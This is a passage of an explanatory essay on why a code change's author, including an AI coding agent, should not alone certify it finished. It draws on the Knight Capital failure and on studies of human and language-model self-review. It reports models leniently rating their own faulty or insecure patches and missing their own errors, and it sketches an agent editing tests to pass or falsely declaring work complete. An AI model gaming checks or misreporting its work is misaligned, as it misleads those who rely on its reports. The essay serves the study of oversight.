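# Why the author of a code change should not certify that it is finished: independent assessment against stated requirements

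## What it means to certify that a code change is finished

A code change is a set of edits to a program, proposed for the version that a whole team shares. Before the team relies on the change, somebody has to decide that it is finished, meaning that it does what people asked for and breaks nothing that worked before. The author, who may now be a programmer or an AI system, is usually the first to say so. Software engineers have long asked how much the author's word should count and who else should have a say, and AI has made the question more pressing.

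### Eight servers at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost a very large sum because of a code change that its staff believed was finished. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router named SMARS, split each customer order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets.

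Knight needed new code in the router by 1 August, when the New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for retail orders. The new code was to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed. It also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function only if the old code was gone; otherwise it would start Power Peg. Power Peg no longer worked, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that made it stop by counting the shares already traded. Knight had not retested the rest of Power Peg after that change.

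From 27 July, Knight's staff copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, no written procedure required a review, and nobody at the firm noticed. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly while the eighth sent out child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't intend to buy and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million and later agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

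Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the market opened, Knight's staff tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have caught the missing server and averted the event. It made this judgement in hindsight, in a settlement where Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it listed other absent safeguards that might also have helped, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The conclusion about the double-check is still hard to dispute, but the kind of check matters. The new code worked wherever Knight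 had installed it, so a reviewer who read every line might have objected to the reused flag but could not have found the missing server. To find it, someone had to start from what the finished change required (new code on all eight machines, Power Peg on none) and inspect the machines.

### Repositories, tests and agents

Programmers on a team keep the agreed version of their program, along with its history, in a shared repository. An author works on a separate copy and then proposes the edits to the others, often as a pull request, which lists the lines added and removed. Merging the change makes it part of the shared version. Deployment, the step that went wrong at Knight, comes afterwards, when the team installs the new version on the machines where it will be used.

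A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and passes if the result matches the expected one. If a shop offers free delivery on large orders, a test might enter an order of €60 and expect a delivery charge of zero. A pass is evidence only about the cases the test's writer thought of, and only if the writer got the expected result right.

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, including code, in response to text. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task over many steps. The model's context is everything it has to go on at a given moment: the instructions, the files it has opened, the test output, and its own earlier messages. A new session doesn't include the earlier conversation unless somebody supplies it again.

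In a mid-2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, professional developers reported that agents wrote about 47% of their code on average (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported from the AI company Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, and that its engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. People who used to write code now spend much of their time deciding whether to believe the agent that wrote it.

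### Checking, reporting, assessing, certifying

Programmers commonly say "I've checked it, it's done," which combines several acts that different people could perform.

Self-checking is the author's own testing and rereading before handing the change over. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues firmly for it in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*. He calls it a dereliction of duty when developers have an AI tool produce a huge untested change and leave reviewers to find out whether it works. He asks authors to try the change by hand first. They should put the system into a suitable starting state, use the new feature, check that it has the intended effect, and then look for cases that break it. After that, they should add an automated test that fails if the new code is removed. He warns against relying on the automated test alone, which he has regretted nearly every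 time. He thinks coding agents should also do both kinds of testing, since they can run the code they write. For example, an agent working on a page's layout can take a screenshot and check it.

Reporting is what the author tells others afterwards. A completion claim is the author's statement that the work is finished, or that some part of it works. The claim may be accurate, but it may also be mistaken or go further than the self-check did. For example, an author who ran three tests and writes "everything works" has claimed more than the tests support. Willison recommends attaching the evidence, such as the commands and their output, so that readers need not take the claim on trust.

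Assessing a code change means comparing it with its stated requirements, a written description of what the change must do that both the author and the assessor can read. The assessor may be a person, a model or another program. The assessment is independent when the assessor did not write the change and judges it against the requirements rather than the author's account of it.

To certify a code change is to give the verdict that others rely on when they treat it as finished. They then merge it, build on it and mostly stop examining it. Assessing and certifying can happen separately, as when a reviewer finds a serious fault but has no power to block the change, or a manager approves a change without opening it.

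The SEC's rule on market access required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls complied with the rule. Knight's compliance department assessed the controls with business and technology staff and concluded that they complied. But the SEC found that the assessment mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they functioned as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, five months before the failure, the chief executive signed a certificate after receiving statements from eight senior employees. It said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is a weaker statement than the rule required, and the chief executive did not notice. The assessors had measured the controls against the firm's own inventory of them, and the chief executive relied on the result.

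Hardly anyone argues against authors checking their own changes. Willison advises them to prepare proof for a reviewer, which is compatible with almost any view of what should happen next. People disagree about whether an author's statement that the change is finished, perhaps supported by good evidence, can also be the final decision. Some teams settle this by custom, and others through approval rules in the repository or industry standards.

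Willison holds that a human must be accountable for a coding agent's work because a computer cannot be. The human who submits that work did not write it, so they can be its first independent assessor. They are assessing the change if they try it out against the requirements, but if they submit it after reading just the agent's summary, they are passing on the agent's completion claim under their own name.

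### What can be independent about an assessment

"Get someone independent to look at it" can mean a different judge, different information or separate control. People often get one of these and assume they have the others. A small invented code change shows how a review can have one without the others.

An online shop wants to offer free delivery when a customer pays at least €50 for goods after any voucher, and to charge €5 for delivery otherwise. A coding agent writes the change but compares the €50 with the price before the voucher. It reasons that vouchers are applied at a later step, so the shop must mean the basket price. It writes two tests, which check that a €60 basket gets free delivery and a €40 basket does not. Both pass, but neither includes a voucher. A customer with a €55 basket and a 10% voucher then pays €49.50 for the goods and wrongly gets free delivery.

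Suppose first that the shop only asks for a different reviewer, either a colleague or a model from another company. The reviewer reads the agent's explanation at the top of the proposal before reading the code, and the only tests to run are the agent's two, which the agent can still edit. Everything the reviewer has to go on comes from the author. The remark about vouchers coming off later sounds sensible, and the reviewer may well let it through.

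Different information means that the judge does not see the author's reasoning. The shop can arrange this while keeping the same judge, by giving the same model a fresh context: a new session with the requirements and the change, but without the conversation that produced the change. The argument about the later step is no longer there to persuade anyone. The words "after any voucher" are, and the model may notice that the code ignores them. But it is the same model, with whatever tendencies led to the misreading the first time, and if it can edit the test files then it can also make an awkward test go away. (Human authors can barely attempt this version. A programmer who wrote the line an hour ago cannot decide to forget why.)

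Separate control means that the author cannot alter the criteria or the tests. Before the work starts, the shop's manager writes the €55 voucher case as a test and locks the file. The agent runs the test in its original session, with its earlier reasoning still in context, and decides for itself whether the change is finished, so only control is separate. The test fails, and the agent cannot rewrite the expected answer. It can still blame the failure on something unrelated and declare the work complete. It can also fix the voucher case and pass every locked test while the code still mishandles a basket of exactly €50, which the manager forgot to include.

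These properties also come in degrees. A teammate who helped plan the change is less of a different judge than a stranger, and two versions of one company's model may be more alike than one would expect from their names. At Knight, a second technician would have been a different judge, but the mistake would have survived the review if that technician had relied on a note saying the installation was complete. Logging in to each of the eight servers would have exposed it.

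### A strong claim and a modest one

The argument against letting authors certify their own work has a weaker and a stronger version, and much of the disagreement arises because people defend one while their opponents attack the other.

The strong version of the claim is that the author is the worst judge of whether the change is finished. Glenford Myers's rule that programmers should not test their own programs tends toward this view. Supporting the claim requires comparing how authors and other people judge the same changes, and showing that the authors do worse. The claim is also easy to refute, because it is false as stated if authors find more faults than some outside reviewers do. They might, since they know things that nobody else does, such as which part they rushed and which case they were never sure about.

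The modest claim is that the author should not be the only one to certify the change. This could be right even if the author is the best single judge available, provided that a second judge catches enough of what the author misses to justify the time and money. Evidence that authors are good at checking their own work therefore weakens the strong claim but may not affect the modest one. Evidence that second judges mostly miss the same faults as the author, or that the faults they catch don't justify the time and money, would weaken the modest claim.

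Knight's failure supports the modest claim, as far as one case can, but not the strong one. The technician who missed the eighth server might also have found it by rechecking the work against a list of all eight.

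## Why people misjudge their own work

In 1979 Glenford Myers published *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook that tells programmers to avoid testing their own programs. The University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015), slides for a software design course, quotes the rule and Myers's reasons for it, then disputes some of those reasons. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the self-check that Willison considers a duty.

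*The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012, third edition) gives different reasons why authors miss errors in their own code. An author who misunderstood the requirements will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. An author also knows what the code is supposed to do, and so may not notice when it does something else. Myers adds that "you really do not want to find errors in your own code anyway". Any of these problems can lead an author to say wrongly that a change is finished, but they call for different remedies.

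### Misunderstanding, expectation and motive

Misunderstanding is the hardest problem for an author to deal with alone. Suppose a human programmer at the online shop made the coding agent's mistake and compared the €50 with the price before the voucher. The programmer might then add a test with a €55 basket and a 10% voucher, but the test would expect free delivery and pass. More tests of this kind would make the programmer more confident without exposing the mistake, because the code and the tests come from the same reading of the rule. *The Unconscious Art of Software Testing*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that the only way to validate knowledge is to compare it with another source of knowledge. Here that could be a colleague who reads the requirement afresh, or the manager who wrote it.

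An author who understands a requirement perfectly can still misread a program's output because they expect it to be correct. For example, the program might print the wrong delivery charge, and the author might glance at it and see the right one. Myers calls this "the eye seeing what it wants to see" and recommends writing down the exact expected result before running the test. An author can do that without help. An automated test is a stronger safeguard because the computer makes the comparison.

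Motive affects which tests the author thinks of trying. Myers argues that people who set out to show that a program has errors will choose test data more likely to expose them. He therefore counts a test as successful when it makes the program fail. He doubts that most programmers manage to adopt this attitude towards their own work late in a project. Myers, Sandler and colleagues (2004), in *The Art of Software Testing, Second Edition*, prefer to have a group inspect the program, partly because people enjoy showing off to others by finding errors, and an author working alone has no audience.

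An assessor who didn't write the change may still share the author's motives. A teammate with the same deadline, for example, may read the requirements independently and still hope to find no problems. Myers extends his rule against testing one's own programs to whole organisations, arguing that testing threatens their schedules and budgets.

The Auckland slides raise some fair objections. Good writers revise their work several times before showing it to anyone, so the comparison with proofreading doesn't obviously support Myers. An outside tester may also have a poor idea of what the customer wants. Myers concedes that the original programmer is better at debugging, which means finding the cause of a known failure and fixing it.

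### People who rejected their own arguments

Myers argued from experience and analogy. Psychologists have tested a closely related idea, that people judge the same reasoning more strictly when they think it came from someone else.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 237 people, recruited online, worked through five short logic problems. For each problem, they chose one of five answers and wrote down their reason. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answers.

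On one problem, the researchers showed participants their own answer and argument as if they were the other person's, and falsely told them that they had originally given a different answer. This substitute answer was the correct one for participants who had answered wrongly, and the most common wrong one for those who had answered correctly. To keep the answer they believed was theirs, participants had to reject their own argument.

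Afterwards Trouche and colleagues described the trick and asked who had noticed it. About half said they had, although most of them could not identify the problem involved. In the main analysis, they left out everyone who said they had noticed.

In a second experiment, 174 other people first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer before the researchers played the same trick.

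| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| People in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |
| Correct answers before the swap | 41% | 43% |
| Correct answers after the swap | 62% | 64% |

Much of the rise in correct answers could come from the study's design. In the first experiment, 59% of the people in the main analysis had started with a wrong answer, and the researchers presented the right answer to all of them as their own. If everyone had ignored the argument and kept the answer presented as theirs, 59% would have finished with a correct answer.

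The rejection rates are better evidence. People rejected their own bad arguments considerably more often than their own good ones, so they were doing more than dismissing whatever they thought a stranger had written. They had not distinguished good arguments from bad while writing them. At that stage of the second experiment, 20% of people with a wrong answer changed it, compared with 24% of people with a right answer.

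The exclusions limit what one can conclude, because people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the swap, so the remaining groups contained a larger share of people who had answered incorrectly. Logic problems are also much smaller than code changes. Still, these people failed to see weaknesses they could see a few minutes later.

The trick disguised who had written the argument and also made participants believe that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement matters a great deal because, in their view, people examine an argument superficially when they already accept its conclusion, even if someone else wrote it. That would explain how the shop's reviewer, who read the agent's explanation first, let the voucher fault through. A more suspicious reviewer can reject good work too, as participants did with over 40% of their own good arguments.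 Researchers have run related experiments on language models judging their own code, where the causes may be different.

### Typing errors

The proofreading analogy is weaker than most writers would guess. In 1993 two psychologists had volunteers spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, the volunteers looked for errors such as "student like" in place of "student life". They found fewer in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others, which fits the popular belief. But they did better on other people's essays when they had already studied a correct copy, so knowing a text could also help. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, the psychologists concluded that extreme familiarity, not authorship itself, was the likely cause, though their groups were very small.

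Other experiments have found no disadvantage in checking one's own writing. In 2009, psychologists used a computer program to introduce errors in small grammatical words, both in passages that people had written and in passages by others. People spotted the errors more easily in their own writing, apparently because the wrong word stood out in a text they knew well. *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* describes a simpler task, in which 36 people wrote an essay and then searched for a particular letter in it and in a stranger's essay. They missed fewer letters in their own essays. In 2022, researchers who tracked readers' eye movements tried to reproduce the disadvantage and failed.

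The belief that people can't see their own typing errors is therefore a poor basis for a rule about code. The 2009 experiment also suggests why authors might do well at this kind of checking. The writers knew what they had meant to write, and the errors differed from it. A programmer who typed the wrong variable name is in a similar position, but one who misread the requirement is not, because the code matches what they meant.

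### Testing what should work

Researchers have found much more consistent evidence of confirmation bias in software testing, where people tend to try cases that should work more than cases that might fail. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005), in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, review experiments in which testers ran about four tests designed to show that the program worked for every one that challenged it. More expertise, a more complete written specification of the requirements and visible errors in the program may all weaken this bias, but they don't remove it. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they invented one and still mostly tested that the program satisfied it.

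Researchers disagree about what counts as a challenging test. Suppose a specification says that a telephone field must reject letters. Typing letters into the field tries an invalid input, but it also confirms a rule the specification already states. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues, in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, would count this test as confirmatory, because they ask whether testers favour cases consistent with the specification. If the specification mentions only digits, a test that goes beyond it might enter a plus sign, which people use in international numbers.

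Researchers in Finland applied this distinction to tests that 43 master's students designed for a music application from a written specification. Most of the students had little testing experience. Their teachers had encouraged them in earlier lectures to think of cases that the specification didn't mention. The researchers identified 18 possible tests of the application's stated behaviour and 50 that went beyond it. Each of the 42 students who produced usable tests covered a larger share of the 18 than of the 50.

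In one experiment, half the students had 30 minutes and half had an hour. Those with less time felt more pressure but showed no more confirmation bias. However, *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023) combined several such experiments and found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias overall. A programmer who tests a change just before a deadline may therefore be more prone to this bias.

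However, the Finnish students had not written the music application, and they still mostly set out to confirm that it worked. Their results can't show that authors are worse than other testers, and they suggest that having somebody else write the tests will not prevent this bias towards confirmation. Whoever writes the tests needs an explicit instruction to look for failures. At the online shop, this would mean trying a basket of exactly €50, a voucher that brings the price just below €50, and a voucher worth more than the goods. Confirming the specification line by line would do little harm if it covered every such case, but specifications are rarely that complete.

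### Authors who review methodically

Watts Humphrey, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, trusted authors much more than Myers did. In 1989 he began developing the Personal Software Process to help engineers measure and improve their own work. In lecture slides on the method, Turk (1997) quotes him as calling reviews "the most important step you can take" to improve as a software engineer. These include personal reviews, in which authors look for defects in their own work before anyone else inspects it.

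Myers and colleagues thought poorly of authors reading through their own programs, partly because they considered it "a completely undisciplined process". Humphrey's method adds discipline by having engineers record the mistakes they make and turn the most troublesome kinds into a personal checklist. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, recommend a break of between an hour and a day before the review, because engineers who start sooner may see what they expect to see, and those who wait longer may forget what they intended. Before running any tests, engineers should then print the code and read all of it once for each item on the checklist, at no more than 200 lines an hour.

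Vallespir and Nichols analysed the records of 92 engineers who took courses in the method between 2005 and 2010. They used only the last three of eight exercises, by which time the engineers had learned the whole process. On average, the engineers' design reviews caught 53% of the defects they had introduced during design, and their code reviews caught 62% of the defects they had introduced while coding. About 26% of the design defects and 21% of the coding defects remained until the first tests.

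These are percentages of the defects that the engineers eventually found, and the tests probably missed some. Vallespir and Nichols suggest assuming that the tests caught only half of the defects that reached them. On that assumption, the reviews caught about 43% of the design defects and 51% of the coding defects, which is still a good result for people reviewing their own work.

The time savings are harder to judge. Fixing a coding defect found in review took about two minutes, while finding and fixing one that first showed up as a failed test took about 14. But the defects that reached testing were different and may have been harder. When Vallespir and Nichols included all the time spent reading and testing, each defect took about 28 minutes in code review, 39 in testing and 42 in design review. The title's "at no cost" is therefore more convincing for code reviews than for design reviews.

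Humphrey's method deals mainly with expectation. The break, the printout and the separate reading for each item make it harder for authors to see only what they expect. The method may also help with motive, since engineers who record their defects have a reason to look for them. It does much less about misunderstanding. The engineers worked on exercises small enough to finish in an afternoon, and Vallespir and Nichols did not observe defects in the requirements. The courses also did not include reviews by colleagues, so we cannot tell from the figures whether another reader would have caught more.

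### The errors that authors leave behind

*How Many Lightbulbs to Change a Tester?* (Kaner, 2003) uses a rough calculation to challenge the idea that programmers can't catch their own bugs. Estimates of how many bugs programmers make, including those they fix before anyone else sees them, run from 15 to 150 per 100 statements of code. The code they hand over commonly has one to three per 100 statements. By these figures, programmers fix between 80% (12 of 15) and 99.3% (149 of 150) of their own bugs. The estimates are loose, and many of these bugs are presumably obvious as soon as the program runs. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that programmers are hopeless at checking their own work.

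The calculation also helps explain why a capable author still needs someone else to check the work. The author has already removed the bugs that were easy for them to spot, so the remaining ones are disproportionately ones they tend to miss. Kaner therefore advises testers to look in the blind spots of programmers and their tools.

Authors are well placed to catch slips, where the code departs from what they intended. These include mistyped names, calculations that use the wrong figure, and mistakes they have made often enough to put on a checklist. Once they know something has failed, they are usually also the best people to find out why.

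They are much less likely to catch a faulty intention or a missing case. Spreadsheets are a close parallel, because building one is a form of programming. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid to construct a wall, a problem designed to be simple and to need no specialist knowledge. Of the finished spreadsheets, 38% contained an error. According to a Society of Actuaries newsletter (2008), the errors people are least likely to find in such models are omissions and faults of logic; people rarely discover errors in their own thinking, and rarely notice that something is missing unless they look for it explicitly. This is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits Myers's account of misunderstood requirements and the results of the testing experiments on cases nobody had specified.

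This evidence does not show that the author is the worst judge, because the proofreading experiments compared people on essays and the personal review data covered only authors. Field data on changes that authors approved themselves come closer to showing it. The case for a second judge is stronger, provided that this person rereads the requirement instead of repeating the author's interpretation of it.

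## Why language models misjudge code they have just written

When a coding agent reviews its own change, it normally does so in the session where it wrote the code, with its earlier messages still in context. Experiments suggest that agents judge their code poorly under these conditions, though researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the session and how much from the model.

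The online shop's agent could wrongly approve its free-delivery code for three separate reasons. It may have misunderstood the task, as it did with the voucher, in which case the code will look right to it even in a new conversation. It may also favour text that resembles its own, and so overrate code in its usual style. Researchers call this self-preference, and usually measure it by having a model choose between its own answer and another model's. Or the agent may treat work in its own earlier turn as settled, and judge the code less strictly than if a user had pasted the same lines into a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gave this last tendency its name.

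If the agent is treating its earlier work as settled, a new session should help. Self-preference could persist in a new session, because the code still looks like the model's own, but a different judge might remove it. A misunderstanding could remain even with a new session and a different judge.

### One patch, two places

In a conversation with a language model, markers in the text label each turn as the user's or the model's. Khullar and colleagues used this format to show a model the same code both with and without making it look like the model had written it.

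The researchers started from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong answers would be plausible. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then wrote patches (code changes) and rated how likely the patches were to be correct, on a scale up to 10. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a fresh context. In a second format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply. In a third, the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The researchers ran the benchmark's tests on each patch to see whether it worked.

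They compared the ratings with the test results using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A model that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates the passing patch higher scores 1.

In the fresh context the AUROC was 0.99, so the ratings would put about one in 100 such pairs in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about eight pairs) when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 pairs) when the model rated the patch in the same reply.

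Ratings rose more for wrong code than for correct code, so the gap between the two narrowed. For a team deciding what to merge, this is worse than the reverse would be, because a reviewer is there mainly to stop changes that don't work. Khullar and colleagues also asked models whether to approve patches that contained security flaws. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be the model's own.

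The effect was strongest on code the model had actually written. When the researchers put another model's patch into the previous turn, as if the judging model had written it, the extra leniency often disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches presented this way. A company that tests its reviewing model on a fixed collection of other people's code could therefore conclude that the model is reliable, then use it to review its own code, where it is less reliable.

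Telling a model who had written the code had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, models told "you wrote this" gave ratings within about half a point, out of 10, of those given by models told that another model had written it. Many recent models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, but changing how much of it Claude Sonnet 4 could produce did not reliably reduce the bias. Both tests used ratings of security risk, so they are only indirect evidence of how models judge whether code works.

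In the LessWrong comments on *Self-Attribution Bias*, the post that introduced the paper, one reader wondered whether a model might be lenient just because the patch appeared in its context twice. The test with other models' patches is evidence against this, since the format was the same and the leniency mostly went away. Another reader was puzzled that almost every model rated GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, even in the fresh context, and asked whether the scores were very informative. That ranking is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99. The drop in AUROC between formats is probably better evidence than the near-perfect starting value, which teams should not expect from a model reviewing code in everyday work. The models also wrote each patch in a single step, whereas a coding agent may work through hundreds of messages before it declares a change finished.

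### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model notices and corrects a mistake it has just made, a more basic task than judging finished code.

In the simplest version, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer, 3, into either the user's message or the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the model politely corrects the user but leaves the same error in its own reply and ends its turn. The other problems included school mathematics with planted errors and harder problems with errors that models had actually made.

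Tsui defines the blind spot as the relative drop in a model's final accuracy when an error is in its own reply, compared with when the identical error comes from the user. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors by the user but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

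These models had the knowledge they needed, since they fixed the error when the user made it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training, because developers train ordinary chat models on example conversations that consist almost entirely of polished answers, without corrections partway through. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. That supports the explanation, although *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats it as an open theoretical question why producing a word should make a model worse at spotting the error in it.

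Reasoning models, whose training material is full of corrections, had a small blind spot or none. One of them recovered slightly more often from school-mathematics errors in its own reply (92%) than from errors in the user's message (89%). Khullar and colleagues did find self-attribution bias in reasoning models, and the difference in tasks may explain why. Their models had to grade a patch they had already delivered, while Tsui's were partway through an answer and could still change it. A model may well learn to backtrack while it works without learning to grade its finished work strictly.

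### Do models prefer their own code?

Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, has been studied for longer, and the findings are more disputed. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare news summaries. The models could to some extent tell their own summaries from those written by other models or people, and they scored their own higher. Further training that made a model better at recognising its own summaries also made it favour them more, which suggested that recognition caused the preference.

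But a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each model's choices with the majority verdict of three outside models. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, chose its own answers over a rival's 52.3% of the time, slightly less often than the outside judges did (54.5%). By this measure, the smallest models were very biased and the larger ones much less so, while reasoning models were not reliably fairer than others. Rewriting both answers in the same style reduced one small model's excess preference for its own answers from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2.

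*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as about equally good. It measured how often a judge picked its own answer, whichever came first, against a baseline of how often it picked a given answer when other models had written both. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no meaningful preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against 42%. These results make it hard to maintain a general rule that models favour their own work, though only three of the 100 questions involved writing code.

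Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues made a more damaging criticism in January 2026. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they argued that many reported figures confuse bias with the difficulty of the question. Researchers usually look for self-preference where a model's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right, because choosing its own answer is then plainly a mistake. But the model has already failed to solve these questions, so it may not recognise the right answer when shown it, and will guess. A model that guesses picks its own wrong answer half the time, and this looks like self-preference.

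As a control, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge voted for it just as often. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own faulty code a 50.1% chance of being better than correct code. It gave other models' faulty code practically the same chance, so it was judging poorly rather than favoring its own work. Across all the tasks the researchers repeated from earlier studies, only 10.4% of the self-preference exceeded this control.

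Some bias remains after the correction, including on code. Seven of the 11 models that judged programming problems still favoured their own faulty code by a statistically significant margin of between one and about ten percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly capable model for its generation, had the largest margin, though it had looked like one of the less biased judges before the correction. All 11 models are now old.

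What remains may have more to do with style than with authorship. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether they had written a given solution to a programming problem. Adjusted for how readily each model said yes, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, little better than chance. Asked to pick their own solution from a pair, the models mostly chose the longer and better documented one. GPT-5 writes long, well-documented code and so seemed to recognise its own work, while Claude Haiku tended to claim GPT-5's code as its own.

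In this experiment, only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own solutions when judging quality with authorship hidden. That preference disappeared when Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and similar decoration and gave the variables neutral names, without changing what the code did. A team worried about self-preference could do the same before a review, but this would hide comments that a reviewer might need.

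Self-preference also matters less for certifying a change than its fame suggests, because most of these experiments made a model choose between two answers, as a system does when it generates several patches and keeps the best, whereas a reviewer must accept or reject a single change. The code ratings by Khullar and colleagues are more relevant. In a fresh context, there was little sign that models rated their own patches more leniently than other models' patches. The leniency appeared when a model had written the code and the code was also presented in that model's own turn. Nobody has explained why both conditions are needed, given how badly models do when asked which code is theirs. A model may find its own phrasing predictable and score predictable text higher, without being able to identify where the text came from.

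### Newer models

The newest models in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues date from August 2025. Nobody appears to have published the same test on models released in 2026, so there is no direct evidence on whether today's coding agents still overrate their own patches. Several experiments on newer models test related questions, but their results conflict.

Two sources suggest that the problem is shrinking. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models an opinion about a moral dilemma, in some cases presented as a memory of their own earlier judgement. Older models stuck to the opinion far more often when it was presented as their own, and the five newer models showed much less of this effect. Anthropic tested whether its models rate a conversation more favourably when they learn that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview,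 that model and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and the models then rated one another's choices. Because the models wrote no prose, the judges had no style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference vanished once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

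The bias returned when the judge was told who had made the selection. The same set of ingredients scored about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when labelled as another language model's. All ten judges leaned this way, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues had found that such statements hardly mattered for code. Labels may have more effect when the judge has no fact to check, as with the originality of a story, than when it can look for a flaw in a program. This is a guess, and it would be only partly reassuring about code, because much of what people ask of a code change, such as readability or sensible error handling, is also largely a matter of judgment.

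### When the model has misread the task

All the biases so far concern errors that a model could recognise in better circumstances. Tsui also tested errors that models had made unaided and left uncorrected. When the same model saw these errors presented as someone else's, it caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so it had known enough to catch those. It may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may have had it but not used it in either setting. A change of setting may therefore help less than the 64.5% blind spot suggests, because that figure comes from errors that Tsui planted or selected, whereas a model's own errors are ones it has already missed.

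Misread or forgotten requirements largely belong to this stubborn group. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that coding agents can return plausible patches that omit required behaviour, and that long work logs and confident summaries often hide the omission. If an agent missed a requirement when it first read the request, that request is the only thing in its context that could remind it.

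Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested how much a fresh session helps a model find errors, rather than rate code. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (Python functions, technical documents and scripts for talks), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the work in four ways: in the original session, in the original session again with the first review in view, in a new session with only the finished work, and in a new session with both the finished work and the original request.

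| Review by the same model | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Original session, one review | 28% | 26% |
| Original session, second review | 23% | 21% |
| Fresh session, work only | 27% | 32% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 22% | 27% |

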